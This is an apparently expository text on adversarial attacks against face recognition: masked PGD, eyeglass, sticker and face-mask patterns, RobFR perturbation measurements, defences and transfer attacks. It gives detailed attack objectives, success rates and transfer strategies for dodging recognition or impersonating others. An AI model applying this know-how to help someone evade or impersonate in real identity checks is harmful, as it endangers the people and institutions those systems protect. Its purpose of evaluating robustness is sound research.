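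The 2016 frame attack differs from masked PGD in a few details. It moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign, averages over small movements of the glasses, and includes the terms for smoothness and printing. In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues nevertheless call PGD a special case of their earlier attack, one that permits a narrower range of changes.

They also tested how much that range matters by limiting how far the attacker could change each value in the frame, starting from glasses of a single colour. The tests were digital and covered four models. Dodging counted as successful if it reduced the probability of the correct name to below 0.01, and impersonation if it raised the target's probability above 0.92.

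| Largest change to the plain frame | Steps | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (31/255) | up to 100 | 37–85% | 3–13% |
| 0.47 (120/255) | up to 300 | 100% | 78–100% |
| Full range | up to 300 | 100% | 88–100% |

A limit of 31/255 is almost four times the usual PGD budget, but it was too small for reliable attacks confined to a frame. The weakest attack also ran for only a third as many steps, which may explain part of the gap in success rates. A limit of 0.47 was the lowest at which the researchers found success rates comparable to those of the unrestricted attack.

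### Stickers and a face mask

Tong and colleagues simulated the eyeglass frame and added two wearable attacks of their own. One places rectangular stickers on the forehead and both cheeks. Together they cover about 20% of the image, three times as much as the frame, but avoid the area around the eyes, which Tong and colleagues consider more important for recognition. The attacker can give every pixel in the stickers its own colour, so the attack is masked PGD with a different *M*.

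The other attack puts a pattern on a face mask of the kind people wore during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cloth is too coarse to hold a different colour at every pixel, so the attacker chooses only a grid of 8 by 16 colours. The program turns this grid into a worn mask as follows:

1. Enlarge the grid to 80 by 160 pixels, so each colour fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels.
2. Place the rectangle on an empty background the size of the face image.
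3. Split it down the middle into a left and a right half.
4. Stretch each half so that its four corners meet the matching points on the face.
5. Join the halves and add the result to the photograph.

Step 4 uses a *perspective transformation*, which reproduces the way a flat surface looks when it is tilted away from the viewer. For each position $(a, b)$ on the finished mask, the program looks up the colour at position $(u, v)$ on the flat rectangle:

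$$u = \frac{h_{11}a + h_{12}b + h_{13}}{h_{31}a + h_{32}b + h_{33}}, \qquad v = \frac{h_{21}a + h_{22}b + h_{23}}{h_{31}a + h_{32}b + h_{33}}$$

The denominator changes across the image, which makes the more distant side of a tilted surface look smaller. Multiplying all nine coefficients by the same number doesn't change the result, so only eight of them are free. Four corners with two coordinates each give the eight equations needed to solve for them. Each half of the mask has its own coefficients, so the mask can bend along the middle of the face.

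The attacker computes gradients through all these steps, back to the original grid. The gradient for one grid colour combines the gradients of all the pixels it fills, so the attacker can brighten or darken those pixels only as a group. Tong and colleagues add momentum but otherwise use the same sign steps as PGD.

The attacks therefore give the attacker very different amounts of freedom. Sharif and colleagues reported the frame's share, and the face mask's share is measured before stretching.

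| Attack | Share of image | Numbers the attacker chooses | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 150,528 | 8/255 |
| Eyeglass frame | 6.5% | about 9,800 | 255/255 |
| Stickers | about 20% | about 30,100 | 255/255 |
| Face mask | about 26% | 384 | 255/255 |

Of the three wearable attacks, the face mask covers the largest area but gives the attacker the fewest values to adjust. In Tong and colleagues' results, the most effective object varied with the model and the attacker's knowledge, so a test that uses only one object could miss weaknesses that another would reveal.

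### Comparing the sizes

Whether a wearable perturbation is larger than a digital one depends on the norm. If an attacker changes *k* values by the same amount *c*, the ℓ∞ norm is *c*, the ℓ2 norm is $c\sqrt{k}$, and the ℓ1 norm, which is the total change, is *ck*. Standard PGD can change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255. An attacker using a frame that covers 6.5% of the image might change about 9,784 values, each by half the pixel range.

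| | PGD at 8/255 | Frame, half the range |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 150,528 | 9,784 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 norm | 12.2 | 49.5 |
| ℓ1 norm | 4,722 | 4,892 |

The frame's total change is almost the same, but the attacker has concentrated it in a small area, so it reaches 16 times the ℓ∞ limit and about four times the ℓ2 length.

The total matters for the straight-line estimate of the loss that PGD relies on. If the gradient had the same average size inside the frame as elsewhere, the two attacks would have nearly the same estimated effect. The frame would have a larger estimated effect if the model were especially sensitive to the area around the eyes. The estimate is only rough, though, because a gradient computed at the original image is a poor guide to the effect of a change of half the pixel range.

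To test attacks that use glasses, a tester has to specify where the attacker may change the image. Enlarging PGD's budget to include the frame wouldn't give a useful test, because it would also allow large changes everywhere else. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 would let the attacker turn the whole photograph into a grey rectangle, and an ℓ2 budget of 49.5 would allow a change of about 32/255 to every value in the image, four times the usual limit.

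### Reasons to keep digital tests

Simulated wearable attacks, like other digital tests, cost much less than trials with real objects, which need printing, volunteers and photography. Tong and colleagues ran the simulated attacks for 200 steps each, compared with 40 for PGD, but 200 steps still take far less time than making and photographing glasses.

Tong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues add that a model's robustness to simulated attacks is a lower limit on its robustness to physical ones, because a physical attack must also work after printing and from changing viewpoints. That limit holds for the most damaging simulated pattern for a given object, but gradient steps may not find that pattern. Accuracy under a simulated attack can therefore be too high an estimate of robustness, for the same reason that accuracy under PGD can be, and it doesn't guarantee robustness to a different object.

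PGD has a clearer advantage: the tester doesn't have to choose an object. The 40 attacks in Wang and colleagues' survey include 13 with stickers, six with glasses, five with face masks, five with makeup and one with a hat. The other ten use visible light, infrared or lasers. A tester can't try them all, and a designer could train a model against the particular object in the test. A tester using PGD still has to choose a budget, but researchers can easily standardise and vary it.

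Wearable tests need an extra control because an ordinary object may cause mistakes without any adversarial pattern. In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues added non-adversarial glasses to photographs, and their first 143-person VGGFace model misidentified 27% of the wearers. The rate fell to about 5% after they included pictures with glasses in its training. Without this control, a tester could mistake a general difficulty with glasses for a successful attack. The problem hardly arises with PGD, because a perturbation of 8/255 doesn't cover any part of the face.

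Some attackers can also submit image files, since commercial services such as Face++ accept photographs over the internet. Sharif and colleagues trained Face++ to recognize ten people, then attacked it by drawing patterned glasses on photographs, without access to the model's internals. They attempted four impersonations, three times each, and all succeeded. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, depending on the pair of people. Such an attacker could use PGD perturbations computed on a substitute model, but would not have to keep them within 8/255.

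Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and colleagues originally intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the solutions so far have not. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, adds a note defending such work as basic research, arguing that it can reveal shortcomings of neural networks that later matter for security.

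## How small a digital change defeats a face recognition model

An attacker who can edit the image file needs much less than the usual budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues tested fifteen ordinary face recognition models and found that changing each pixel value by less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale fooled the system on half of the photographs. They needed a version of PGD for open-set systems, which have no class scores and therefore no cross-entropy loss to raise.

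### Attacking a distance

Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image *x*, rescaled to length 1. Yang and colleagues compare two images by the squared distance between their embeddings:

$$D(x_1, x_2) = \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2^2$$

The system accepts the images as the same person if *D* is below a threshold τ. To dodge recognition, the attacker moves the new photograph *x* away from their own stored photograph $x_r$:

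$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D(x+\delta,\; x_r)$$

The attack succeeds once *D* reaches τ. To impersonate a victim with the stored photograph $x_v$, the attacker does the opposite:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D(x+\delta,\; x_v)$$

The attack succeeds once *D* falls below the threshold τ. The algorithm uses the gradient of *D* instead of the gradient of the loss and is otherwise unchanged. The threshold does not affect the direction of the steps.

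Since the embeddings have length 1, $D = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where θ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 for identical embeddings, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. Many systems use the cosine instead of the distance. The two gradients differ only by a factor of −2, so the attacker takes the same sign steps either way. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) compares both objectives in attacks on software that replaces faces with fictitious ones. With gradients from ArcFace, an average of 20.1% of the outputs still matched the original person under the cosine objective, and 20.0% under the Euclidean one.

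If the attacker compares the altered image with the original, *D* starts at 0, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the image. Using a random start or comparing with a different photograph of the same person solves this.

### The RobFR measurements

Yang and colleagues used the standard list of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They tested dodging on 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and impersonation on 3,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Software located each face and cropped it to 112 by 112 pixels.

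Four of the fifteen ordinary models were public versions of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The team trained the others to separate the effects of architecture and loss function, using the same loss for six architectures and the IResNet50 architecture for five losses. They also tested nine defended models and two commercial services, which they could attack only by transfer.

For each pair, they raised the budget until the attack succeeded, then narrowed down the smallest successful budget with ten rounds of binary search. If the attack failed at 1 and succeeded at 2, for example, the next attempt would use 1.5. The median of these budgets is the change at which the attack fools the system on half of the pairs. They used the basic iterative method with 20 steps because PGD performed about the same.

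The paper gives no unit for its medians, but they must be levels on the 0-to-255 scale. It writes its transfer budget as ε = 8, and a change of 1.5 would be impossible if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The table lists eight of the fifteen models in order of threshold.

| Model | Threshold τ | Median change, dodging | Median change, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet50 with AM-Softmax loss | 1.083 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
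| FaceNet | 1.159 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 1.301 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| ArcFace | 1.432 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| CosFace | 1.507 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| IResNet50 with CosFace loss | 1.552 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ResNet50 | 1.618 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.619 | 1.28 | 0.77 |

Across all fifteen, the medians range from 1.06 to 1.78 levels for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. A budget of 8 is therefore at least four times each of these medians. Image files store whole numbers, so an attacker who saved the result would have to round these changes to one or two levels, which is still far too little for a person to see.

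Random changes of this size barely affect the model's output. *Envisage* (2026) added random noise to part of 51 face photographs and found that ArcFace's cosine typically shifted by 6 millionths per unit of ℓ2 length. The median ℓ2 attack on ArcFace in RobFR has a length of about 160 on the same pixel scale. Random noise of that length would shift the cosine by about 0.001, whereas crossing the threshold usually takes a few tenths. *Envisage* treats its measurements as a rough bound on how far an edit can move an embedding, which may be reasonable for ordinary edits but not for edits computed to fool the model.

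Yang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models such as ArcFace were not substantially more robust, and that architecture mattered more than the loss function. Their dodging figures support the second conclusion, since the medians vary more across architectures with the same type of loss (1.17 to 1.78) than across losses on IResNet50 (1.41 to 1.78). For impersonation, however, the medians vary more across losses (0.92 to 1.41) than across architectures (0.77 to 1.09). Each model also has its own threshold, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the network itself.

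### Other attacks on the same models

A stronger attack succeeds with a smaller change. The table gives the median change for ArcFace. Each ℓ2 figure is the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so it measures the typical change per value.

| Attack | ℓ∞, dodging | ℓ∞, impersonation | ℓ2, dodging | ℓ2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 1.97 | 1.42 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
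| Basic iterative method | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| With momentum | 1.62 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Carlini and Wagner | – | – | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The order is the same for all fifteen models. Even a single-step attack needs a change of less than 3 levels, probably because the straight-line estimate of the distance is fairly accurate so close to the original image. Momentum makes the white-box attack slightly worse.

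Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. Yang and colleagues replaced its class scores with the embedding distance, so that for dodging the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(\tau - D(x+\delta,\, x_r),\; 0\big)$$

The second term is positive only while the system recognises the attacker. Once it reaches zero, the attacker only has to shrink the perturbation. A search over *c* sets the balance between the two terms. For dodging, this attack needed 3% to 9% less change than the basic iterative method, but it took 100 steps instead of 20.

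### Why impersonation needed the smaller change

Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, make the usual argument that impersonation is harder than dodging because it has fewer ways to succeed. Yang and colleagues also call it harder, but in their white-box results impersonation needed a smaller ℓ∞ change than dodging on all fifteen models except FaceNet.

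The usual argument applies to closed-set systems. In RobFR, the system only compares two photographs. Dodging has to raise the distance between them above a threshold, and impersonation has to lower it below the same threshold, so the attack that starts closer to the threshold is likely to be easier.

An image can impersonate a victim and still match the attacker. ArcFace's threshold of 1.432 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between embeddings. If the attacker's and victim's embeddings are perpendicular, an image whose embedding is halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so the system accepts it as both people. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes that few researchers have studied how impersonation relates to dodging (evading recognition as oneself), and proposes a method for achieving both with one image.

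The threshold therefore matters a great deal. RobFR's most accurate threshold gives equal weight to false accepts and false rejections, whereas a bank or a border agency would want far fewer false accepts. Rosberg and colleagues list ArcFace thresholds for three false accept rates. The table shows these thresholds converted to squared distances. Suppose a matching pair starts at a distance of 0.6 and a non-matching pair at 2.

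| False accept rate | Threshold | Distance to cover, dodging | Distance to cover, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.52 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.38 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

With these starting distances, impersonation becomes the harder attack only at the strictest setting. RobFR's results fit this explanation fairly well. On the eight models with thresholds above 1.5, dodging needed 29% to 66% more change than impersonation. On four of the five with thresholds below 1.4, it needed either less change or at most 20% more. The fifth, trained with AM-Softmax loss, has the lowest threshold but still needed 53% more change for dodging, so the threshold can't fully explain the difference. Its embeddings may lie closer together.

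The size of the change needed also depends on which faces are paired. RobFR uses a fixed list of victims, whereas a real impersonator could pick a lookalike who starts closer to the threshold. Likewise, someone whose stored photograph is old or badly lit starts closer to escaping recognition.

### What the defences bought

Yang and colleagues tested three defences that alter the image before recognition and six kinds of adversarial training. They trained the general-purpose versions, PGD training and a variant called TRADES, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and nine steps per image.

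| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, dodging | ℓ∞, impersonation | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |
| PGD training with ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 |
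| PGD training with AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 |

JPEG compression and fewer colour levels gave no protection against the Carlini–Wagner attack (last column), compared with undefended IResNet50 models, which have medians of 0.70 to 0.85 for dodging. JPEG compression does seem to help in the earlier columns. Random resizing did better against Carlini–Wagner, but Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by adapting their attack to the randomness.

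Adversarial training raised the median ℓ∞ change needed to about 10 levels, so an attack with a budget of 8 would fail on more than half of the pairs. The improvement was smaller under the ℓ2 norm, where the medians rose about threefold. For dodging, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 12% to 17% less change than the basic iterative method on these models, a larger gap than on ordinary ones. This suggests that testing with 20 steps of the basic iterative method somewhat overstates the robustness of the adversarially trained models.

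Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from above 99%, and the loss is worse than the table's figures suggest. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested four adversarially trained models from the RobFR library with a threshold that wrongly accepts only 1 in 1,000 non-matching pairs. The models recognised just 13% to 52% of matching pairs, so someone trying to evade them would succeed about half the time or more without altering anything. At their most accurate thresholds, the same models recognised 60% to 88% of matching pairs but wrongly accepted 7% to 17% of non-matching pairs.

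### Newer face models

More recent face models seem no harder to fool with small pixel changes. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* uses models including a 100-layer ResNet trained with ArcFace's loss and a vision transformer trained with the newer AdaFace loss. In its white-box dodging test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, 20 steps of PGD succeeded on 26.4% of images with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and on 99.8% with a budget of 0.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images are 112 by 112, these budgets correspond to typical changes of about 0.33 and 0.99 levels per value. The dodging medians for RobFR's ordinary models, 0.58 to 0.91, fall in the same range.

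The smaller budget was much more effective on FairFace, a dataset of mostly non-white faces, where the attack succeeded on 89.9% of images. Most people in Labeled Faces in the Wild are white, so a single average over that dataset may not show that the system is much easier to fool for some groups.

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison for transformers in *StyleAT*, using a different kind of attack that follows gradients through an image generator to change features such as age, pose and lighting. They attacked seven face models at a false accept rate of 1% and also asked 181 people to compare faces. The model figures below are for 216 matching pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, while the people saw photographs from that collection and a second one.

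| Strength of edit | Swin Transformer | Six convolutional networks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1–99.5% | about 85% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 90.3–94.4% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 69.4–77.8% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 39.5–52.2% | 33.2% |

The transformer did best at all three strengths in the table, but at strength 3 it beat MagFace, a convolutional network, by only one pair. At strength 1.5, MagFace did slightly better, with 88.9% against 88.0%. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformers in general, warns that early claims of their superior robustness often came from comparing large, heavily trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. The last column shows that people stopped recognizing the person sooner than the models did, so many of the models' failures may be reasonable responses to a face that really has changed.

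DiffPrivate, an earlier attack of this type, seems to exploit a weakness more like the one PGD exposes. At its strongest setting, the models recognised an average of 35.5% of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 16% from the second collection, while people recognised 47%. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise to its visible edits, and that filters such as JPEG compression removed much of its effect.

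*FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reports much lower success rates for PGD, but its test seems to have been a transfer attack, so the rates are poor evidence that the models are robust. PGD with a budget of 8 hid only 7.7% of faces from an ArcFace model, 2.1% from CosFace and 0.8% from AdaFace, whereas a white-box attack with that budget should hide nearly all of them. In the same test, TI-DIM, a method designed to transfer between models, hid 23.0% of faces from ArcFace, three times as many as PGD.

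### What would show that the weakness has shrunk

The smallest change that defeats a robust face model would have to be much larger, at a usable threshold. For example, the model might accept at most 1 in 1,000 non-matching pairs, recognise about 99% of matching ones, and still require changes well above 8 levels for both dodging and impersonation. RobFR's adversarially trained models require changes that large only for the median pair, and they recognise far fewer than 99% of matching pairs.

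Shapira and colleagues may have found an easier defence. They fine-tuned two existing models on edited faces, to which they added two steps of PGD at 24/255, and the models still recognised 99.5% of unaltered matching pairs at a 1% false accept rate. Adding PGD raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 percentage points. But their tests used edits made with image generators, so the smallest pixel change that fools these models is still unknown. A search like RobFR's would settle this if it used more steps, restarts and at least one attack with a different objective.

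The median also understates the security risk. Even with a median of 10 levels, an attacker could be able to impersonate a tenth of users with a change of one level, so researchers should report the most vulnerable pairs as well.

A mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of robustness than any failed attack. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* includes a model by Paik and colleagues that lets one calculate a perturbation size that provably won't change its decision. At a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, the model recognised 84% of matching pairs. This was far more than the adversarially trained models recognised, but well below the 99.7% that ordinary models reach at stricter thresholds.

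## PGD and wearable attacks compared, with and without knowledge of the model

An attacker who has a face recognition model can fool it by changing each pixel value by one or two levels. Without the model, the attacker has to rely on a transfer attack. Tong and colleagues measured how often PGD and three wearable attacks succeed in each situation, using the same models for all four attacks.

### Five networks and four kinds of attacker

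Tong and colleagues attacked VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace networks of increasing depth (ArcFace18, ArcFace50 and ArcFace101). They tested each network both as an open-set system and as a closed-set classifier of 100 people. The closed-set test used one photograph of each person, so one percentage point in the results corresponds to one photograph. The open-set test used one frontal photograph of each of 100 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild and compared it with a second photograph of the same person.

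PGD took 40 steps with a budget of 8/255. The wearable attacks took 200 steps and could give the eyeglass frame, stickers or face mask any colour. Tong and colleagues also tried other digital attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, but these were either weaker than PGD or impossible to turn into universal attacks.

They gave the attacker four levels of knowledge:

- no knowledge, so the substitute differs from the target in both architecture and training photographs;
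- the training data, so the attacker trains other architectures on the target's own photographs;
- the architecture, so the attacker trains the same kind of network on other photographs;
- full knowledge, which allows a white-box attack.

When the attacker doesn't know the architecture, they use an ensemble of the other four networks as the substitute and combine their scores. When the attacker doesn't know a closed-set model's training data, the substitute is trained on different photographs of the same 100 people. Tong and colleagues left out attacks that query the target, considering them less practical because they require so many queries.

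### Dodging a closed-set system

The table gives the percentage of photographs that the system misidentified after each attack.

| Model | Attack | No knowledge | Training data | Architecture | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | PGD | 40 | 51 | 93 | 94 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 23 | 28 | 70 | 99 |
| | Stickers | 5 | 6 | 47 | 98 |
| | Face mask | 26 | 32 | 63 | 100 |
| FaceNet | PGD | 83 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
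| | Eyeglass frame | 13 | 16 | 90 | 100 |
| | Stickers | 1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| | Face mask | 30 | 42 | 83 | 100 |
| ArcFace18 | PGD | 87 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 6 | 6 | 44 | 100 |
| | Stickers | 1 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| | Face mask | 27 | 33 | 71 | 100 |
| ArcFace50 | PGD | 87 | 90 | 81 | 99 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 9 | 12 | 44 | 99 |
| | Stickers | 0 | 1 | 14 | 94 |
| | Face mask | 29 | 36 | 67 | 99 |
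| ArcFace101 | PGD | 81 | 78 | 86 | 96 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 3 | 3 | 26 | 98 |
| | Stickers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 95 |
| | Face mask | 26 | 36 | 54 | 99 |

With full knowledge of the model, every attack succeeded at least 94% of the time, and PGD was the weakest of the four on VGGFace. With no knowledge of the model, PGD still succeeded on 40% to 87% of photographs, compared with 26% to 30% for the face mask, 3% to 23% for the eyeglass frame, and at most 5% for the stickers.

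The face mask transferred best of the three wearable attacks, although it gives the attacker by far the fewest values to adjust. Its coarse grid of colours may help, because the attacker can't fit fine details that affect only the substitute model. The mask also covers the largest area, but area can't be the whole explanation, because the stickers cover three times as much of the image as the frame and transferred worse on four of the five models.

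### Why the architecture helps more than the training data

Averaged over all models and attacks, knowing the training data raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points compared with no knowledge, and knowing the architecture raised it by 34. Knowing the training data was more useful only for PGD on ArcFace50. Tong and colleagues conclude that leaking the architecture is much more dangerous than leaking the training data.

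This is probably because the attacker follows the substitute's gradients, and networks with the same architecture tend to have similar gradients. But the closed-set experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Tong and colleagues started each closed-set model from a public open-set network and trained it further on 15,000 photographs. If they built the substitutes in the same way, an attacker who knew the architecture also had the target's starting weights, which held most of what the network had learned about faces. The training data was only those 15,000 photographs, and an attacker without it still had other pictures of the same people.

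In an open-set experiment that avoids the shared starting point, Tong and colleagues trained a second FaceNet on a different set of photographs and attacked it with PGD. The images fooled the original FaceNet 94% of the time. PGD images made for one ArcFace network fooled another ArcFace network, trained on the same data but with a different depth, only about 50% of the time. The difference between these rates supports their conclusion, but the targets differ, and ArcFace may simply be harder to fool than FaceNet.

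"No knowledge" is also a looser condition for the ArcFace networks, because an attacker who doesn't know the architecture of ArcFace50 still has the similar ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 in the ensemble. These similar networks may have helped PGD reach 81% to 87% on the ArcFace models, compared with 40% on VGGFace. But they aren't necessary for a result that high, because PGD reached 83% on FaceNet, which has no similar network in the ensemble.

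### What momentum and ensembles add

Tong and colleagues measured how much momentum and the ensemble contributed to their transfer attacks. In this test, the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture. The figures are average success rates over the five closed-set models.

| Attack | One substitute | One, with momentum | Four substitutes | Four, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
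| PGD | 32% | 43% | 72% | 79% |
| Eyeglass frame | 7% | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| Stickers | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Face mask | 23% | 33% | 30% | 36% |

For PGD, the ensemble helped far more than momentum. An attack that fools four different networks at once is more likely to exploit a weakness that a fifth shares. The ensemble's advantage in practice is probably larger than the table shows, because the figures for one substitute come from whichever of the four worked best on the target, and a real attacker couldn't know which one to choose. For the face mask, momentum alone helped slightly more than the ensemble alone.

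PGD's large lead over the face mask therefore depends on the ensemble. With one substitute and no momentum, the average gap is 9 points instead of 43. On VGGFace the order reverses, with success rates of 8% for PGD, 17% for the frame and 18% for the mask.

Neither technique did much for the frame or the stickers. Tong and colleagues leave transferable wearable attacks with pixel-level patterns as an open problem.

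### Open-set systems

In the open-set test, the attacker without knowledge again used an ensemble of the other four networks. Tong and colleagues report these dodging rates for two targets:

| Model | PGD | Eyeglass frame | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 26% | 79% | 56% | 67% |
| FaceNet | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |

On open-set VGGFace, PGD was now the weakest attack and the eyeglass frame the strongest. On both networks, all the wearable attacks did better against the open-set version than the closed-set one, while PGD did worse. Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable overall, but these two were less vulnerable to PGD.

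The high rates on VGGFace are unusual. In a wider set of open-set tests with one substitute at a time, the frame and sticker attacks had success rates of only about 20% in most cases. The face mask again did considerably better than PGD.

Part of the reversal may come from the objects themselves. A frame or mask of any colour hides some of the face, which could push a genuine pair over the distance threshold. Plain glasses caused many mistakes in one of Sharif and colleagues' tests. Tong and colleagues don't report a test with plain objects, so it is unclear how much of the 79% is due to the adversarial pattern.

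### Impersonation

For closed-set impersonation, each person's target was the next person on the list of 100. The attack succeeded only if the system gave the target's name.

| Model | PGD, no knowledge | Best wearable, no knowledge | PGD, full knowledge | Frame, full | Stickers, full | Mask, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 11% | 1% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| FaceNet | 23% | 1% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
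| ArcFace18 | 18% | 1% | 100% | 89% | 94% | 77% |
| ArcFace50 | 13% | 2% | 87% | 67% | 58% | 60% |
| ArcFace101 | 14% | 1% | 96% | 58% | 50% | 73% |

Without knowledge of the model, the wearable attacks succeeded in only 8 of 1,500 attempts across all five models. Knowing the architecture raised their success rates to 21% to 28% on FaceNet but to no more than 5% on the other models, while PGD reached 35% to 100%.

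Open-set impersonation followed a similar pattern. In tests on 100 pairs of different people, wearable attacks computed on a substitute model succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases, while PGD succeeded much more often.

### How well the figures rank the attacks

Nearly all the full-knowledge dodging rates are close to 100%, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Full-knowledge impersonation rates are more informative because they leave more room for differences. On ArcFace50 and ArcFace101, PGD's impersonation rates were 20 and 23 points higher than those of the best wearable attack, even though PGD took only a fifth as many steps.

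With 100 photographs, sampling error is large. For an observed rate *p* on *n* photographs, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% interval:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z = 1.96$$

Applied to dodging on VGGFace, it gives:

| Test | Attack | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, no knowledge | PGD | 40% | 31–50% |
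| | Face mask | 26% | 18–35% |
| | Eyeglass frame | 23% | 16–32% |
| | Stickers | 5% | 2–11% |
| Closed-set, full knowledge | PGD | 94% | 88–97% |
| | Face mask | 100% | 96–100% |
| Open-set, no knowledge | PGD | 26% | 18–35% |
| | Eyeglass frame | 79% | 70–86% |

The reversal on open-set VGGFace is far too large to be sampling error, and so is PGD's lead on closed-set FaceNet and ArcFace when the attacker has no knowledge of the model. The difference between the mask and the frame on closed-set VGGFace could easily be chance.

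PGD's last place on VGGFace with full knowledge is also weak evidence. The mask fooled the model on all 100 photographs and PGD on 94, so they differ on only six. If the two attacks were equally strong, each of those six would be equally likely to favour either one, and all six would favour the same attack about 3% of the time. That would be mildly convincing on its own, but it is one of 15 comparisons between PGD and a wearable attack at this level of knowledge. PGD's gaps to the frame and the stickers are smaller.

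These intervals account only for variation from the choice of photographs. Rerunning the same attack can also change the result. When each batch contains one photograph, Tong and colleagues' universal attack is an ordinary individual attack, yet four of its 20 closed-set success rates differ from those in the first table, by up to 3 points. Retraining the substitutes would add further variation.

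Errors on unaltered photographs matter less in the closed-set test. Even if the stickers' entire 5% success rate on VGGFace came from such errors, the order of the attacks without knowledge of the model would stay the same. Among photographs that VGGFace recognised correctly before they were altered, the success rates would be 37% for PGD, 22% for the mask, 19% for the frame and zero for the stickers.

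Researchers can avoid this guesswork by reporting a success rate for unaltered images. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which attacks face recognition with an image generator, does this for impersonation. Between 0.8% and 13.6% of its unaltered images already passed as the target, depending on the model and the photo collection. The 1% or 2% success rates that Tong and colleagues' wearable attacks achieved without knowledge of the model would be undetectable against a baseline like that.

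The budgets are the hardest part of the comparison, because a change of 8/255 to every pixel value has no natural equivalent in eyeglass frames. PGD's transfer rate would probably fall with a budget of 2/255 and rise with one of 16/255, so the ranking depends partly on the budget chosen. The attacks also use different numbers of steps, and Dong and colleagues showed that more steps don't always help a transfer attack. The wearable attacks' 200 steps may therefore have raised their success rate with full knowledge of the model but lowered it without that knowledge.

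### Later transfer attacks

Later researchers made digital attacks transfer better by using more varied substitute models. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) train one set of substitutes from public weights and another from random weights, and save copies of each at several points during training. They also adjust the copies' internal features to make them harder to fool. In their tests, this attack transferred better than earlier ones. Tong and colleagues' figures of 11% to 23% for PGD impersonation without knowledge of the model may therefore understate what a digital attacker can now achieve.

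Wearable attacks have improved too. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) uses a generative model to build patterns for patches and respirators from face-like features. The idea is that different networks are more likely to respond alike to such features than to arbitrary pixel colours. The method outperformed SemanticAdv, an earlier one whose slight changes to facial attributes had difficulty fooling a model when confined to a patch, even in a white-box attack.

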